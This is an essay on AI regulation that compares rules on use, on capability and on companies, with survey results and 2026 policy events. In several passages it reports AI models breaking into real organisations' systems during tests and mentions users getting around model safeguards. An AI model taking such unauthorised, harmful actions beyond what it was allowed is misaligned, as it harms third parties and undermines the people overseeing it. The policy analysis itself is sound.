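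A developer that hosts its own chatbot can spot a suspicious account and close it, whereas a calculator's maker never sees what people calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that judging an account from hundreds of requests is much easier than training a model to judge each request correctly. They want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

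Howard's comparison works better for open-weight models, because their developers lose control of them after release. But this also makes the release decision more important, since it is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

A law can also require less than a guarantee. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, as Ball and Ramakrishnan explain. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, discuss giving responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That may be the bank making the payment in the case of a forged invoice, but it is more likely to be the company hosting the model when an account requests 40,000 forged school letters.

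### Present harm and speculation

Some critics mainly worry about where attention goes. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that regulators should focus on the harm companies were already doing rather than on imagined future machines. A *Nature* editorial that year, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", made a similar complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

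Any claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, in which talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment in AI, and these distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, that ChatGPT attracted it and the faster development then made people worry. It accepts that technology executives who ask to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of catastrophe made those executives prominent.

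In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined the narrower question of whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with different participants in each: 3,000 people in the United States in February, 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK in May, and 4,800 in the United States in June.

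In each experiment, three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

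The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P value because they tested many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
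|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

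Only one of the seven estimates is a fall, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. It came from May and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the June estimate of impact, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but in June participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

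These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms. They don't show what years of such coverage would do, or how governments divide their money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open. A minister could remain just as worried about deepfakes and still spend the whole AI budget on testing models for biological risks.

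US states have passed laws against some present harms from AI. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and over half ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Nobody knows whether states would have done more if people had talked less about catastrophic AI risks.

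Money may be a bigger concern than laws. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that keeping advanced models away from bad actors may divert funds and political effort from upgrading computer infrastructure. Comparing government budgets and staffing over several years would test this claim better than another public opinion survey.

### Allies who want different laws

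People who prefer rules on use can disagree about almost everything else:

| | What they want governments to do | What they want from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Perault | Enforce existing law against people who misuse AI | No new rules on how they build models |
| Howard | Regulate high-risk applications | No liability for what others do with general-purpose tools |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Strengthen defences outside the model, such as email scanners | Monitoring and reporting of misuse, if they host models |
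| Wang and colleagues | Regulate uses and their consequences | Responsibility for some harms further down the supply chain |
| Gebru, Bender and colleagues | Regulate companies' present practices | Disclosure of their training data, and accountability for what their products generate |

Perault and Gebru could therefore both oppose the same capability rule. Perault would object that it burdens developers, while Gebru might object that it does too little to hold them accountable for what they are doing now.

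Rules on use are not necessarily lighter than rules on capability, because far more organisations use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. The definition was so broad that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. In the EU, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses because of their cost, while the rules for the most capable models went ahead.

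Regulators also need much more information to enforce a rule on use than one on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US companies build frontier systems, so regulators could easily contact all of them directly. To enforce a rule on AI in hiring, regulators would need to know which employers use it, for which decisions and with what results.

Perault wants technical training for prosecutors and better sharing of information between agencies, but his essay doesn't propose any system for collecting that information, such as surveys, a reporting duty or access to usage data. Complaints from victims may be enough to start a fraud investigation. But job applicants usually don't know when software has unfairly rejected them, so nobody complains and the law against discrimination goes unenforced.

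Anyone who wants policy to focus on use therefore has a strong reason to support the kind of monitoring that Stein and colleagues propose, because without it the policy would mostly cover harms whose victims know what happened to them.

### The case for rules on capability

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For many harms, a government can wait, learn from the first cases and then act, although this leaves the first victims unprotected. The EU, for example, banned nudification tools about eleven months after the Grok scandal. Supporters of capability rules are most worried about harms where the first case could be a disaster, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help.

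Suppose releasing a certain kind of model creates a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people. The chance of ten years without an attack is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a regulator who waits ten years for evidence of harm will probably see none. Because the regulator would also see none if the risk were zero, they would have to rely on capability tests instead.

Open-weight models make waiting riskier, because a developer can't recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. Punishment also may not deter people who misuse these models. Government hackers work for the state that would have to arrest them, and Wang and colleagues note that anyone can easily move a model from one country to another.

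Although Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on use, they would accept rules on the technology itself if they meet three conditions:

- rules on use are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology
- the benefits outweigh the harms

Their examples include biological weapons, but also face recognition and sexual images of real people, both of which already cause harm. Requiring image generators to block these images would restrict a capability to address a present harm. Whether to regulate use or capability is therefore a separate question from whether to address present or future harms.

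Even for biological weapons, governments can regulate more than AI models. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for hazardous biological material and license researchers. Wang and colleagues warn that AI could weaken these barriers by combining steps, speeding up the work or finding ways to use materials that nobody controls. They want regulators to check which barriers still work, which requires monitoring laboratories and suppliers as well as AI.

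Capability rules also have a measurement problem. The EU and California both use computing power as a stand-in for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how OpenAI's o1 model showed the weakness of this approach in September 2024. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, partly because it used more computing power after training to answer each question. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in those subjects, but was almost certainly trained with too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it.

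Even counting the computing power is hard. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it, the law has to specify whether the lost work counts. A rule could refer directly to dangerous abilities instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

A dangerous model can also add little risk if people could already do the same harm with other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to assess "marginal risk", the additional risk compared with existing models and other technology. They reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in automatically finding software flaws, but substantial risk in creating sexual images of people without their consent. They made the judgement about software flaws before AI agents did nearly all the work in some of the break-ins of 2026, so regulators would need to repeat such assessments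 regularly.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant to control superintelligent AI would make things worse. They prefer resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, which is a good reason to monitor real-world harms whichever kind of rule a government chooses.

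Companies have interests on this side of the debate too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal law in 2026 that would adopt California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, and override state laws. OpenAI would have to follow one set of rules for frontier models instead of several, and states would lose some of their power to set stricter ones.

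### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that models and uses are both poor targets for frontier AI rules. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's own procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. US regulators therefore often supervise financial companies as a whole, whereas they approve drugs one by one because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

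They suggest, for example, a law for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI. The threshold would exempt small firms, and officials could track spending more easily than changes in training methods. The law could also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a thief who steals the company's secret training methods.

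Disclosure would also be simpler under a company-based rule. A capability rule might require a developer to report on each new model, which raises the question of how much an old model can change before it counts as new. A company-based rule could instead require a report every few months on dangerous behaviour in any of the company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other possible duties, from appointing a chief risk officer to inspections like those at nuclear power plants, but don't say which they prefer.

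Their biggest worry about their proposal is that dangerous abilities could spread to cheap models from companies below the spending threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it, although courts and regulators have ways of treating related companies as one.

The proposal also covers only frontier AI. It leaves out specialised systems such as facial recognition, so it would not have helped Robert Dillon, the crabber whom police arrested in Florida. The company behind the homework chatbot would be far too small to be covered.

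### Damage without a malicious user

In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests. No criminal had asked them to, so a policy of punishing people who misuse AI would not have applied.

A supporter of use-based rules could reply that testing is a use and the developer is the user. Laws against hacking already forbid unauthorised access, but they often require intent, and Anthropic thought its models had no internet connection. Context mattered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because the same models could not have attacked anyone from a sealed environment.

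Capability rules also have limits in these cases. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for a model that does damage during testing. The danger also depended on more than skill. In the exercise Anthropic later built to provoke the same behaviour, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than Mythos 5.1. The two versions presumably had similar hacking skills, so a test of skill alone would probably not have revealed the difference.

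Company-based rules fit these incidents best because they could cover how a developer runs its tests, chooses suppliers and controls internet access. The US government has moved in this direction, but with few binding requirements. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government may also let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

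After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House task force called incident reporting a national security obligation. But its statement did not specify a penalty for companies that fail to comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

### Government access before release

The US government has also intervened because of what models can do, without waiting for someone to misuse them. The White House first intervened informally, over Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. Dean Ball, who had by then left the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

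In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that Anthropic then suspended everyone's access to the Mythos models because it could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. News reports said the government and a company using the models had found a way around some safeguards. According to Lawfare, Anthropic replied that many openly available models had the same weakness.

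If Anthropic was right, withdrawing its models may have removed little danger. But a weakness that causes little harm in an ordinary model could cause much more in one that is exceptionally good at hacking. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what the models could do once someone bypassed their safeguards, and how that compared with the alternatives.

An executive order that June also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Some officials wanted to go further, including Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, who called for developers to prove that models are safe before release, as drug companies must for drugs. Even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, seemed to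 accept that models like Mythos need a staggered release, according to Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*.

These events weaken the case for governments ignoring capability until somebody misuses it, since even officials wary of regulation were unwilling to wait. But they also show how arbitrary a capability policy can become when it isn't based on law. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* objects that companies' freedom to release models increasingly depends on secret standards and officials' discretion. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

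Secrecy is a particular problem for this kind of policy because incident databases don't record the harms the policy prevents. If officials delay a model and no attack follows, the delay may have prevented one or achieved nothing. Officials could publish how many models they examined, how many they delayed and what sort of danger they found, without revealing how to exploit it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

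The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent both companies document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

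Perault could fairly cite this as support for his argument, because the FTC is relying on existing law against unfair or deceptive practices, which his essay lists, rather than on a new AI law. But the agency is using that law to examine how developers test and protect their models, which is very close to the regulation of development that Perault opposes.

The inquiry also shows how little a government may know when it relies on enforcement after the fact. Like the EU's AI Office, the FTC had to ask for basic information about incidents months after some of them happened.

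Consumer law may not fit all of the incidents either. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children while knowing that it isn't, the FTC has a fairly straightforward case. But the organisations that AI agents broke into during tests were not necessarily customers, and nobody had promised them anything. The FTC might have to argue that the tests were unfair to those organisations or that the companies misled their own customers about safety.

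Courts may settle some of these questions. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, so even an inquiry under ordinary consumer law could in effect regulate how a company builds AI.
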